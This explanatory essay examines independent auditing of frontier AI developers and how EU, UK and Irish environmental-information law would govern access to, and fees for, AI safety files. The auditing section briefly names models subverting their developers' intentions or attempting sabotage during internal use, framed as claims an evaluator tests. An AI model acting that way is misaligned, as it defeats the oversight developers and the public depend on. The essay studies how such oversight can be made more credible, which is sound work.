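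OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says that the company changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, but that the researchers maintained their main conclusions had not changed. The researchers add in their published statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

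Both accounts can be true, because a report can keep its conclusions and still leave readers less alarmed if its most worrying finding moves from the first page to the tenth. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol kept both its tone and its conclusions after OpenAI's review, so the Hugging Face report seems to have been edited more heavily. A redaction statement covers only missing information, so it would not reveal a change of emphasis. Evaluators could disclose such changes too, or give an outside body the draft from before the developer's review.

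According to thezvi, after the investigation OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

### Whether access produces evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a more systematic approach in January 2026, eight months before the promises about embedded evaluators. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

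Level 1 matches the best current practice, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it as the baseline for developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

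METR's work at Anthropic looks like a step towards level 2. The Transluce pilot is probably closer to level 1, since it covered only a few selected models and tests. Neither comes close to ruling out deception, because both companies decide which systems the evaluators can access.

The proposals for auditor independence include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A new nonprofit would oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. OpenAI's November protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but each assessor still negotiates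 its own terms.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain if developers commission more audits. But the paper's proposals would also subject these organisations to accreditation and inspection, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to relying on access. An evaluator can have a desk, a laptop and thousands of transcripts and still be unable to show that a model is safe. The Hugging Face investigators had more transcripts than they could read and depended on unreliable tools to search them. Developers might also point to the evaluators in their offices as proof of safety before those evaluators have any findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access,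 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

One reply is that access is necessary but not sufficient. No auditor, however skilled, can check from outside whether a company rewarded deception when training a model. Experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho partly support both positions, because the value of deeper access depended on the task and on how much data and computing power the auditor had.

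Another reply is to require methods that use access to produce evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking the company's preferred ones, keep a traceable record of their work and make their procedures reproducible where possible. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which will test four specific claims, shows what this might look like. Two of these are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. A single transcript of a model attempting sabotage would disprove the second, whereas a general statement that OpenAI manages its risks well would be much harder to disprove.

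The weak point of this reply is that outsiders can't reproduce the evidence. They can't repeat a test on an internal model or inspect the transcript behind a redacted passage, so they have only the evaluator's word for the results. A second evaluator with the same access could rerun a sample of the tests and publish whether the results matched. Developers would have to pay for more computing and share their secrets with another group, but the public would no longer have to rely on one evaluator that the developer had chosen.

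## What public bodies may charge for environmental information

A public authority that holds a copy of an AI safety file may charge no more than a reasonable amount for any environmental information in it, such as figures on energy use.

That limit comes from the Aarhus Convention, which took effect in 2001 and has 47 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998). The EU put the convention's access rules into Directive 2003/4/EC, which member states must write into national law. The UK did this in *The Environmental Information Regulations 2004* and kept them after it left the EU. Scotland has similar regulations. The directive covers national and local authorities, but the AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which answers requests under separate EU rules.

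### How a request works

Anyone can request environmental information, wherever they live, without giving a reason. The convention, as reproduced on the legal website LawPlayer, requires authorities to respond "without an interest having to be stated". A journalist can ask a regulator about a data centre's energy use without revealing her story, and a commercial auditor doesn't have to mention that it plans to resell the findings.

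In January 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that member states can require people who request environmental information to give their real name and address, as the lawyer Bollard reports in *No right to anonymity*.

The convention gives authorities one month to answer, or two if the request is large or complex. The UK allows 20 working days, which an authority can extend to 40 if the complexity and volume of the information make it impracticable to answer sooner. A 600-page file that needs 20 hours of work could justify the extension, so the requester might wait about eight weeks.

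A UK authority that wants payment in advance must tell the requester the amount within 20 working days. The time limit for responding is then paused until she pays, and the authority can drop the request if she hasn't paid within 60 working days. If she thinks the charge is too high, she can ask the authority to reconsider, free of charge, and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for information rights.

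### The charging rules

Article 4(8) of the convention lets countries allow their authorities to charge for supplying information, but the charge "shall not exceed a reasonable amount". Authorities that intend to charge must give applicants a schedule of charges that shows when they may levy or waive a charge and when they require payment in advance.

Article 5(1) of the directive prohibits authorities from charging people to use public registers or lists of environmental information, or to examine the information they requested on site. Article 5(2) allows a reasonable charge for supplying information. Article 5(3) requires authorities that charge to publish a schedule of fees and explain when they charge and when they waive the fee. Under Recital 18, which guides interpretation of the directive, charges should generally not exceed the actual cost of producing the material.

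Regulation 8 of the UK regulations lets an authority charge for making information available, but not for access to registers or for inspection at a place it provides. The charge must not exceed what the authority "is satisfied is a reasonable amount". Scotland's version also forbids any fee above the authority's cost of producing the information requested.

An authority that does not publish a schedule of charges can lose its right to charge. In a 2013 case against Leeds City Council, a UK tribunal held that the council could not charge at all because it had not published one, according to the ICO's *Charging for information under the Environmental Information Regulations (EIR)*. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Charging for environmental information* (2025) takes the same position.

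### Which costs count

Neither the convention nor the directive defines a reasonable amount. According to the European Commission's submissions in the case (2014), the CJEU first had to interpret the phrase under the 2003 directive in *East Sussex County Council v Information Commissioner* (2015). PSG Eastbourne, a property search company, had asked the council for environmental information to supply to people involved in a property deal. The council charged it £17, made up of standard fees of £1 to £4.50.

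The council based its fees on the annual cost of a team that maintained a database and answered requests, plus a share of overheads, and made no profit. The Information Commissioner decided that the council could recover only expenses such as postage and photocopying. During the council's appeal, he conceded that it could also charge for staff time spent on individual requests. The tribunal asked the CJEU whether the fees could also cover part of the database's upkeep and the overheads.

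The CJEU held that every cost in the charge must relate to supplying the information, and that the total must be reasonable. The upkeep of a database doesn't relate to supply. Member states must set up registers, lists and facilities for examining information and let people use them for free. The CJEU reasoned that it would be contradictory to make people who request copies pay for the upkeep of a database that others can consult at no charge.

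The costs of supplying information include postage, photocopying and the staff time spent on an individual request. Staff time covers searching for the information and putting it in the required form. The authority can also charge for the share of its overheads that corresponds to this time, but not the share that corresponds to maintaining the database.

The way an authority calculates its hourly rate can make a large difference to the charge. Suppose a team costs £240,000 a year including overheads and works 6,000 hours, 1,500 of them answering requests. If the authority spreads the whole cost over those 1,500 hours, it will charge £160 an hour. Under the CJEU's approach, it can charge only the cost of an hour's work, which is £40. A 12-hour search would then cost £480 instead of £1,920.

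Even a charge made up entirely of permitted costs may be too high. The CJEU rejects any interpretation of "reasonable" that may deter people from asking for information. To judge whether a charge has that effect, a court must consider the requester's finances and the public interest in protecting the environment. The charge must not exceed what the requester can afford and must not appear objectively unreasonable.

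An authority can't justify a high charge by pointing out that the requester is rich. The tribunal in the East Sussex case thought that £17 was unlikely to deter anyone buying or selling a property. The CJEU replied that the charge also had to seem reasonable to the public. It still expected the council's fees to pass this test once the council removed the cost of the database from them.

An authority's charge is open to outside review, even though the UK regulation only requires the authority to be "satisfied" that the amount is reasonable. The CJEU accepted limited review by UK courts, provided they use objective criteria and check both the types of cost and the total. The ICO makes its own objective assessment when someone complains.

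### Charges for refusals and redaction

An authority can't charge for refusing a request. The CJEU established this in *Commission of the European Communities v Federal Republic of Germany* (1999), a case about the EU's earlier directive of 1990. German rules let federal authorities charge people whose requests had been refused, although the authorities could reduce the fee to a quarter or waive it. The CJEU held that a state could charge for supplying information but not for the administrative work connected with a request, so an authority that supplied nothing could not charge.

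If a regulator spends 20 hours on an AI file and then withholds all of it as commercially confidential, the requester therefore owes nothing. Authorities have sometimes charged anyway. Glasgow City Council took a fee from a woman who had asked about a road resurfacing, then told her that it could not release the information. The Scottish Information Commissioner criticised the council and said that an authority must decide, before sending a bill, whether it can release the information.

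The Commission also argued in the German case that authorities should charge only exceptionally, when finding and sorting the information takes a very long time. The CJEU disagreed because the 1990 directive expressly allowed charges. It also found that the Commission had not proved that Germany's charges of up to 10,000 Deutschmarks (about €5,100) were unreasonable.

In 1999 the CJEU ruled that states may not pass on the entire cost of a search, particularly indirect costs. It is unclear how this fits with the 2015 East Sussex ruling, which allows charges for staff time and a share of overheads as long as the total is reasonable. An authority that charged for every hour of a 12-hour search could rely on the 2015 ruling, while a requester could reply that the 1999 ruling requires the authority to absorb some of the cost.

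The law on charging for redaction is even less settled. Germany charged its highest fees, 2,000 Deutschmarks or more, for unusually laborious requests, especially those in which staff had to remove many passages to protect public or private interests. The CJEU did not rule on these fees because the Commission had not challenged them on that ground. In its East Sussex judgment, the court allowed authorities to charge for putting information "in the form required" but did not mention redaction.

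An authority can argue that a document with confidential passages is not in a form it can release until staff have removed them. A requester can argue that redaction protects the authority or a third party, not her, and is closer to the administrative work that the CJEU excluded from charges in 1999. She could also point to the EU's Open Data Directive on the reuse of public documents (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), which expressly lets some public bodies recover the cost of protecting commercially confidential information. The 2003 directive on environmental information has no such wording, which slightly favours the requester, although the two laws have different purposes.

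The UK's two regulators also disagree about charging for redaction. The ICO strongly discourages charging for the time staff spend considering exceptions and redacting, because these decisions are subjective and can take a long time in borderline cases. The Scottish Information Commissioner lets authorities charge for redaction, but not for deciding whether an exception applies.

### Copying charges in Murcia

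The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee examines complaints that a country has broken the convention. It is not a court, but the regular meeting of the convention's member countries usually endorses its findings. In one complaint, a Spanish environmental justice association argued that Spain had breached Article 4(8) by making people pay for information about a decision on a housing development in the city of Murcia, according to UNECE (2008), the UN body that hosts the convention.

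The authority in Murcia had charged €2.15 per photocopy when the usual price in the city was €0.03, according to a presentation by Tafalla (2015), a law librarian at the University of Barcelona. The authority had also refused to supply the information on a CD-ROM, which would have cost €13. In December 2009 the committee found against Spain on the copying charge, the refusal to supply a digital copy and a four-month delay.

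At Murcia's price, 600 pages would cost €1,290, compared with €18 at the usual price. An authority could similarly inflate the charge for an AI file by insisting on printing an electronic document and charging for each sheet. The UK regulations make this harder, because the authority must supply the requested format unless another format is reasonable or the information is already easily accessible to the requester.

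### Whether authorities can charge for staff time

A later finding by the same committee, on Moldova's charges for weather and water data, may rule out charges for staff time altogether. Casemine's *Aarhus Compliance Findings as Binding Interpretations for EU Environmental Information Charges* quotes the committee's reasoning that authorities should provide information they hold for free or for no more than "the reasonable material costs", such as postage or copying. They must not charge for producing or collecting the information, or for "any other indirect cost". The countries' meeting endorsed the findings against Moldova in 2021.

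This is difficult to reconcile with the East Sussex ruling. The committee limited charges to material costs, and an employee's time is not a material cost in the sense of its examples. Staff time on a particular request could be called a direct cost, since the authority would not otherwise have incurred it, but that would not make it a material cost.

A dispute over a €15 fee has brought the question to the CJEU. Save Leitrim, an Irish environmental group, asked the state forestry company Coillte for its correspondence about a certification audit. Coillte billed the group €30 for an hour and a half of "search, retrieval, compilation & copying" at €20 an hour, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information's *Save Leitrim CLG and Coillte*. Coillte later halved the charge to €15 because some of the material was already public, and it charged nothing for the electronic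 copies.

Judge Humphreys of Ireland's High Court treated the small sum as significant in *Save Leitrim Environmental and Biodiversity Company Ltd by Guarantee v Commissioner* (2025), noting that a deposit of €1 or €2 is enough to make almost everyone return a shopping trolley. In November 2025 he asked the CJEU whether the Moldova decision means that authorities can no longer charge for staff time.

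Humphreys proposed that the answer should be yes. He accepted that the East Sussex ruling was valid when the CJEU made it, but argued that the countries' endorsement of the committee's findings counts as a later agreement on what the convention means. Courts must take such agreements into account when interpreting a treaty. Casemine's *Save Leitrim Environmental and Biodiversity Company Ltd by Guarantee v Commissioner* (2025) summarises the opposing arguments from Coillte, which contends that the East Sussex ruling still binds Irish courts, and the Irish state, which argues that a decision under international law cannot override EU law.

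The outcome probably depends on what the countries agreed to in 2021. If they endorsed only the conclusion that Moldova had breached the convention, the CJEU can keep its earlier ruling, because Moldova's charges were unlawful on either view. If they also endorsed the reasoning, the case for changing the ruling is much stronger. Humphreys's view that a conclusion makes little sense without its reasons is persuasive, but governments often vote for a result without accepting every step that led to it.

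He also asked whether Ireland may charge more for environmental information than for comparable requests under its freedom of information law. Under that law, authorities charge for searches only when the cost reaches about €101, so Save Leitrim's request would have been free. The CJEU had not yet ruled, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Charges for Requests to Public Bodies for Environmental Information*.

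The ruling will bind EU member states but not the UK, whose courts no longer have to follow new CJEU judgments. However, the UK is still a party to the convention, so requesters there can cite the Moldova finding directly.

### The price of the 600-page file

The invented request is for a 600-page electronic file that takes 12 hours to find and 8 hours to redact. The example assumes that a national authority holds the file and that every page counts as environmental information, though few AI safety files would be entirely environmental. An authority that holds a mixed file has to separate the environmental information from the rest. In 2020 the Scottish Information Commissioner found East Lothian Council's charge unreasonable to the extent that it covered information that was not environmental.

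The 600 pages cost nothing to copy because they are electronic. On paper they would cost about £60 in the UK, at the guide price of 10p a sheet. That price comes from a 2006 Information Tribunal case in which a council had charged a man £6 per document for copies of the planning application for his house.

The search would cost £300 at £25 an hour. The UK government set that rate for freedom of information requests, and the ICO considers it a useful starting point for environmental ones. Authorities can set their own rates, and the University of Southampton's *Charges for information provided under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004* charges £25 an hour only for the time of its more junior staff. Specialists who understand AI test results could cost more.

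The authority may not be able to charge for all 12 hours. Under ICO guidance, authorities should not make requesters pay for poor record-keeping. If the search would have taken 2 hours in a well-kept archive, the authority should charge for 2 hours, or £50. Scottish authorities also can't charge for time spent finding out whether they hold the information, and they can't round up small amounts of time. If an employee spends five minutes on each of 40 documents and the authority bills 15 minutes for each, the requester pays for 10 hours instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

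The 8 hours of redaction would cost £200 at the same rate, if the authority could charge for them. If staff spent 3 of those hours deciding what to withhold and 5 removing it, a Scottish authority could charge £125 for the 5 hours. The ICO would discourage any charge for the redaction.

| Item, at £25 an hour | Compliance Committee's approach | CJEU's East Sussex ruling | ICO | Scottish Information Commissioner |
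|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 electronic pages | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 12 hours of searching | £0 | Up to £300 | Up to £300 | Up to £300 |
| 8 hours of redaction | £0 | Unsettled: £0 to £200 | £0 | £125 for 5 hours |
| Highest total | £0 | £300 to £500 | £300 | £425 |

These totals are upper limits, and the authority would still have to show that the amount was reasonable. The ICO would probably reject a £300 charge if the file could add to public understanding of the environment. It found that a charge of £325 for the agendas and minutes of planning meetings would clearly deter requesters. It also rejected a £75 charge for correspondence about a large development, even though the requester had sent the same council 83 requests in a year. The Scottish Information Commissioner likewise thinks authorities should charge only in limited circumstances.

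In Ireland, a 12-hour search would cost €240 at Coillte's rate of €20 an hour. If the CJEU agrees with Humphreys that authorities cannot charge for staff time, the search would be free. If Save Leitrim wins only on the comparison with freedom of information law, the authority could probably still charge, because the cost is well above that law's €101 threshold for fees.

An authority would charge the journalist, the university researcher and the commercial auditor much the same. None of them has to give a reason, and the Scottish Information Commissioner considers it unreasonable to base a fee on how the requester might use the information. The ICO does accept charges for property searches, where the information mostly serves a private transaction worth hundreds of thousands of pounds. The auditor's request would be different because the file could inform the public whoever asked for it.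 An authority can charge people on low incomes less, and the East Sussex ruling may require it to do so.

The auditor might pay more to reproduce parts of the file in a report for clients. UK rules on the reuse of public sector information usually limit the charge to the marginal cost of copying and supplying it, and an authority can't charge twice for the same cost. But those rules cover only documents whose copyright the public body owns. If the developer wrote the file, the auditor would need a licence from the developer.

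If the authority withholds part of the file, it can charge only for the part it releases. If it released 150 of the 600 pages, dividing the search time evenly between pages would give 3 hours, or £75. But neither the directive nor the UK regulations contain a formula, and the authority could argue that it had to search the whole file to find those pages.

The requester could also ask to read the file at the authority's offices. Both UK regulators think the authority could still charge for locating the information, though not for letting her read it. The ICO gives the example of a council that pays £50 to retrieve old maps from a salt mine. This interpretation could be challenged, because Article 5(1) makes on-site examination free without mentioning search costs. It makes little difference for an electronic file, since the copy is free anyway.

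Low charges have a drawback for requesters, because an authority that cannot recover its costs has more reason to refuse a large request as "manifestly unreasonable". The ICO suggests this option to authorities that find a request too burdensome. The journalist might do better to ask for only the pages on energy use, which staff might find in an hour. UK authorities must give reasonable advice and assistance, so she can ask them how to narrow her request.

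### Principles for other kinds of information

A government that wanted to limit what AI developers charge for test data or evaluation reports could borrow several of these rules, starting with the ban on profit. The ban has a narrow exception for authorities that supply information commercially and need the income to keep collecting and publishing it. These authorities, such as Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, can charge a market price. In Scotland an authority can't charge a market price for information that it collects as part of its normal functions. Under a similar rule, a developer could not profit from selling the results of tests that the law already required it to run.

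The ban on charging for the cost of creating the information would matter most for AI, because running an evaluation costs far more than copying the results. A researcher who asked for the scores would pay only for the copying.

Developers run safety tests mainly to decide whether and how to release a model, so they would have incurred the cost even if nobody had asked for the results. They could still fairly object that nobody has reimbursed them, whereas taxpayers fund a council's database. The objection is stronger for work they do only because of a request, such as redaction, and environmental law is least settled on the cost of that work.

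The test for deterrence would need some adjustment for AI material. Courts and regulators have applied it to single requests, but an AI researcher may need files on many models. A charge of £300 might seem reasonable for one file, but at that rate a comparison of 20 models would cost £6,000. A rule could cap the total charge per project.

The requirement to publish a tariff would be the easiest to transfer to AI developers, because it doesn't depend on who paid for the information. It also has an effective penalty, as Leeds City Council found. Under the same rule, a developer without a published tariff would have to supply the material for free, and could not set a price after learning that the requester was a journalist.

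## Which AI material counts as environmental information, and who must supply it

The limit on charges applies only to environmental information supplied by a public authority, so anyone relying on it has to show that the material is environmental information and that the law binds whoever holds it. A private developer can charge any price for its energy figures, and an authority's fee for a jailbreak log (a record of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompts) will usually depend on other laws.

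In the UK, this classification also affects whether a requester sees the document. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Information law* (2017), the environmental regulations presume disclosure, and almost all their exceptions require the authority to weigh the public interest. The ordinary freedom of information law has no such presumption, and some of its exemptions are absolute.

### What the definition covers

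The European Union's *Directive 2003/4/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) covers "any information in written, visual, aural, electronic or any other material form" on a list of subjects. A chat transcript or a spreadsheet of test scores can therefore qualify, just as a printed report can, if it contains information on a listed subject. The list includes elements of the environment, such as air, water, soil, land and biological diversity, and factors that affect or are likely to affect them, such as energy, noise, radiation, waste and emissions.

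The broadest entry covers measures and activities that are likely to affect the elements or factors, or that are designed to protect the elements. These include policies, laws, plans and programmes. Narrower entries cover reports on how environmental legislation is working and the economic analyses used for the measures.

Human health and safety count as environmental information only "inasmuch as they are or may be affected by" the state of the environment. This condition excludes a lot of AI safety material, because most tests for dangerous abilities are about harm to people. A test of whether a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine concerns health but not the environment, while a test of its advice on drinking from polluted wells is more likely to qualify.

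Article 2(3) of the Aarhus Convention covers nearly the same information as the directive's definition, but in three groups instead of six. The CJEU interprets the directive in the light of the convention, so the differences in layout rarely matter.

### How courts limit it

Read literally, the entry for measures and activities would cover almost everything a government does, since almost all of it uses energy. Courts have tried to prevent such broad coverage without defeating the law's purpose of helping people understand and take part in environmental decisions.

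The leading case is the CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig and Bundesminister für soziale Sicherheit und Generationen* (2003). Glawischnig, a member of the Austrian parliament, asked the government which foods made from genetically modified soya and maize had broken labelling rules, who made them and what penalties the makers had paid. The CJEU held that information with only a minimal connection to the environment is not environmental information. Information about official checks does not generally qualify, even if what the officials check affects the environment. It can qualify if the checks are intended to protect the environment, but the labelling rules were meant to inform consumers and remove obstacles to trade, so the information Glawischnig requested did not qualify.

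That ruling concerned the older directive of 1990, and the CJEU itself described the 2003 definition as wider. UK courts still apply its reasoning.

England's Court of Appeal took a broader view in 2017. Henney, an energy expert, had asked for a government review of the communications and data part of the programme to install smart electricity meters. The government argued that a data network would not affect the environment. The court held that the review was information "on" the whole programme, because the programme could not succeed without the network. Henney made his request in November 2012, so it took more than four years to settle which law applied to it.

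The court also said that, in other cases, it may be relevant why someone produced the information, how important the information was to that purpose, how they meant to use it, and whether access would help the public to follow or influence decisions. But not every document about a project that affects the environment is environmental information.

The closest case to an AI evaluation is the Upper Tribunal's *DfT, DVSA and Porsche Cars GB Ltd v Information Commissioner* (2018), about a government safety test on the throttle of Porsche's Cayman sports car. John Cieslik, a Porsche owner, wanted the test results. He believed that Porsche had designed the throttle to cheat noise tests, which Porsche denied. A lower tribunal had ordered disclosure, reasoning that the test affected the air because testers had to run the engine, which produced emissions.

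The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from such decisions, overturned this, holding that the lower tribunal had confused the steps needed to carry out an activity with the activity itself. On the lower tribunal's reasoning, an employee's claim for mileage expenses would be environmental information. The agency that tested the car had no environmental role, the test had no environmental purpose, and the results would not have helped anyone take part in decisions about the environment. Cieslik's wish to use them in an environmental argument made no difference. In *Throttling Environmental Information*, a commentary for Panopticon, the barrister Christopher Knight calls the lower tribunal's reasoning "patently ludicrous".

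A government institute that runs a model through thousands of hacking tasks uses a good deal of electricity, but that does not make the model's scores environmental information.

Ireland interprets the definition more broadly. In 2020 its Court of Appeal held that even a land sale can be a measure, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *AIE Update Broadening the Scope of Environmental Information*. The possibility that the measure will affect the environment must be real and substantial, not just theoretical, but the effect need not be probable.

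*Ms X and ESB*, a decision by Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, Ger Deering, goes further still. A woman asked ESB, the country's mostly state-owned electricity company, for the insurance policy covering its installation of smart meters. The policy was general and did not mention smart meters. The Commissioner decided that the whole policy was environmental information, because it insured many operations that affect the environment and because publishing it would strengthen public trust in those operations.

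That reasoning has no obvious limit, since a payroll or an office lease also supports a company's operations. But the Commissioner relied on ESB's clear environmental role, which an institute that tests AI models lacks. The decision would help an Irish requester seeking a data centre's contracts more than one seeking a hacking evaluation.

Requesters may also struggle to get technical documents recognised as environmental information. A European Commission report found that some national authorities were reluctant to classify them that way, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

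### Applying the definition to AI material

The energy used to train a model is one of the easiest cases, because the directive names energy. A training run that used 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity from a grid emitting 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would cause about 10,000 tonnes of emissions, far more than a minimal connection with the environment. The directive lists energy as a factor, separately from measures, so energy doesn't have to be a measure. A developer could still argue that the figure merely describes a product, but the Upper Tribunal accepted only that a feature of a product, such as the weight of a phone, is not a measure.

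The number of computing operations used in training is a harder case. An expert can estimate energy use from it, but the Upper Tribunal held that information does not become environmental just because it sheds light on something that is. Cieslik lost after arguing that the safety test cast doubt on the car's carbon dioxide test. A requester might do better by asking how the developer arrived at its energy figure. Under the directive's recitals, authorities should disclose on request the method used to compile environmental information, and if the developer calculated energy use from the number of computing operations, that number is part of the method.

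Water is an element of the environment, and a data centre that draws large amounts of it affects rivers and groundwater. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* says the energy and water figures that data centres report to an EU database "almost certainly" meet the Aarhus Convention's definition of environmental information. It also cites a finding against Slovakia in which the convention's Compliance Committee treated information about a power plant's raw water supply as environmental.

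The definition of environmental information does not require precision, so it can cover an estimate of one model's water use. The best argument against covering it is that a data centre may run hundreds of models and nobody meters the water for each, so any figure for one model would be a rough share of the total. A small figure also counts, since a document showing that a data centre uses little water is still about water. The more serious dispute is whether operators can keep these figures confidential.

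If a model runs a chemical plant by setting temperatures, opening valves and deciding when to release waste water, an audit of the model's reliability is probably environmental information. Running the plant is an activity likely to affect the environment, and the model is as important to that activity as the data network was to the smart meter programme. The audit might also show how often the plant came close to a spill.

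The plant's owner could reply that an audit is an official check, like the labelling checks in Austria, or a product safety test, like the one on the Porsche. The Austrian comparison is weak if the audit was partly meant to prevent pollution, because the CJEU made an exception for checks with that purpose. The Porsche comparison would work better for an audit that covered only password security or injuries to workers from machinery, or for the developer's general evaluation of the same model before any chemical company had bought it. That evaluation does not become environmental information when a customer connects the model to a plant.

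On the Upper Tribunal's approach, a general hacking evaluation that tests attacks on a power grid is too remotely linked to the environment to count as environmental information. The purpose of the test matters more than its subject, and the purpose here is to measure what a model can do to computers. A requester could point out that energy is a listed factor and that a blackout can stop sewage pumps and send raw sewage into rivers, but that damage depends on a long chain of further events.

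The answer could change if an energy ministry ordered the same test to decide how to protect its smart meter programme. The results would then be important to a programme that affects the environment, and the Court of Appeal's ruling in Henney's case would support disclosure. The ministry could still withhold passages that would help attackers, because the directive has an exception for public security.

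The case for treating a test of whether a model helps make a pathogen as environmental information is stronger than it first appears. Biological diversity is an element of the environment, and its components include genetically modified organisms under the directive. Air and water are also elements, and people can catch diseases through them. The requester could also argue that the test is designed to protect the environment, which would bring it within the CJEU's exception for protective checks.

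The test is hard to class as environmental information because it measures what a model knows. No organism is released, and a score on a set of laboratory questions rarely shows a real and substantial possibility that one will be. The purpose is also normally to protect people from infection by other people, rather than to protect the air or water. The case would be much stronger for a test about poisoning a reservoir or spreading a crop disease, though such a test would also be an obvious candidate for the public security exception.

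A requester could also argue that every check under the AI Act is partly environmental, because Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims. The weakness of this argument is that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but does not mention the environment. A court would probably look at the purpose of the particular rule, as the CJEU did with food labelling.

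**A log of jailbreak attempts** has the weakest claim to be environmental information. A few users may have sought advice on dumping chemicals illegally, but that would be incidental to a log kept to improve the model's safeguards. The Upper Tribunal refused to treat stray passages in the Porsche test report as environmental when the rest of the report was not. A column showing the energy used by each query might count, since energy is a factor in its own right, but the text of the conversations would not.

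The hypothetical 600-page file would probably contain several of these kinds of material. If 15 pages covered energy and water and the rest covered hacking, deception and jailbreaks, the limit on charges would apply only to those 15 pages. An authority would handle the other 585 under its ordinary access law, with different fees and exemptions. Cieslik's request likewise went back to a lower tribunal under the Freedom of Information Act.

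### Who counts as a public authority

The directive binds government and public administration at every level, whether or not a body has any environmental responsibilities. It also binds anyone who performs "public administrative functions" under national law, and anyone who provides public services relating to the environment under the control of one of those bodies. The last two groups can include private companies.

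The CJEU explained how to identify public authorities in *Fish Legal, Emily Shirley v Information Commissioner* (2013). In August 2009 Fish Legal, the legal arm of an English anglers' federation, asked two privatised water companies about their discharges, clean-up operations and emergency overflows. Emily Shirley asked a third company about sewerage capacity in her village in Kent. None replied in time, and the Information Commissioner decided he could not act because the companies were not public authorities.

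The CJEU held that a company performs public administrative functions if the law entrusts it with services of public interest and gives it special powers to provide them, beyond those that private persons normally have in dealing with one another. The water companies could force landowners to sell land, make byelaws, impose temporary hosepipe bans and, under strict conditions, cut off customers. The CJEU left it to the UK tribunal to decide whether these powers were special. In 2015 the tribunal ruled that the companies were public authorities, as Landmark Chambers' *Fish Legal v Information Commissioner* (2015) reports.

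A company can also be covered because the state controls it. A company that provides environmental services is under control if it has no genuine autonomy in how it provides them, because a public authority can exert decisive influence. The authority might do this by giving directions, requiring approval for decisions, appointing or removing managers, or withholding money that the company needs to survive. The CJEU said that very detailed rules, backed by supervision and fines, can also leave a company without real autonomy, although the UK government and the companies had argued that regulation was different from control.

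How a company qualifies also determines how much it must disclose. If it has special powers, the duty covers all the environmental information it holds. If it qualifies only through state control, the duty covers what it holds in connection with its environmental services, and it must supply the information when that connection is uncertain.

### Which AI organisations the law binds

An ordinary AI developer is not a public authority, because it has no powers such as compulsorily buying land or making byelaws. It can write terms of use and close accounts, but any company can do that under a contract its customers have agreed to.

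State regulation makes an AI company a public authority only if the company also has public responsibilities or provides public services relating to the environment. Governments are regulating AI in increasing detail, and the AI Act has precise duties, supervision and fines, all of which the CJEU mentioned when discussing state control. But selling a chatbot is not a public service relating to the environment. A developer could qualify by running a flood-warning system for a ministry that dictated how it worked. Even then, it would have to supply only information connected with the warnings, and would not have to disclose its training energy figures.

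A requester might get further by asking an electricity or water company with special powers than by asking the developer. Such a company may hold records of what a data centre consumes, and it must answer requests for any environmental information it holds. The consumption records would cover the building rather than a particular model, and the company might argue that they are commercially confidential.

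Whether the directive binds a state-owned laboratory depends on the laboratory's legal form. The CJEU's first category includes every public-law body that the state has set up and that only the state can dissolve, so a national laboratory of this kind is bound even if it does only AI research. An ordinary company in which the state owns shares is bound only if it has special powers or an environmental role under state control. State ownership helps to prove control, but an AI laboratory with neither special powers nor an environmental role would still fall outside the directive. The question is simpler in the UK, because the environmental regulations also bind bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act, which include companies wholly owned by the government.

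It can be unclear whether a state-owned body is a public authority under the EU directive on environmental information, as Ireland's dispute over its state broadcaster, RTÉ, shows. A High Court judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, found that practice differed substantially across Europe and that most countries did not apply the directive to their public broadcasters. In March 2025 the court referred the question to the CJEU. State-owned AI laboratories could likewise be treated as public authorities in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

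A government testing institute is much easier to classify, because it is part of the public administration. The directive binds it even though its job is security, not the environment. The directive covers information that an authority possesses and has "produced or received", so a developer's document counts once the institute has a copy. If staff only read the document on the developer's own computers, the institute probably doesn't possess it. A developer that wanted to keep its energy figures private could therefore show them to the institute without sending a copy.

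The directive covers information that someone physically holds on behalf of a public authority. A contractor does not become a public authority by storing a ministry's files, so a requester should send her request to the ministry. For example, if a ministry hires a commercial auditor to examine a model that controls a chemical plant, and the auditor keeps the report on its own servers, the ministry cannot refuse a request on the ground that the report is held elsewhere. The reasonable charge applies as if the report were in the ministry's own archive.

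The status of the auditor's working papers is less certain. If the contract gives them to the ministry, the auditor holds them on the ministry's behalf. If the auditor keeps them to defend itself against future complaints, it can argue that they are its own. Audits for other clients stay private, even if they are on the same server and concern the same model.

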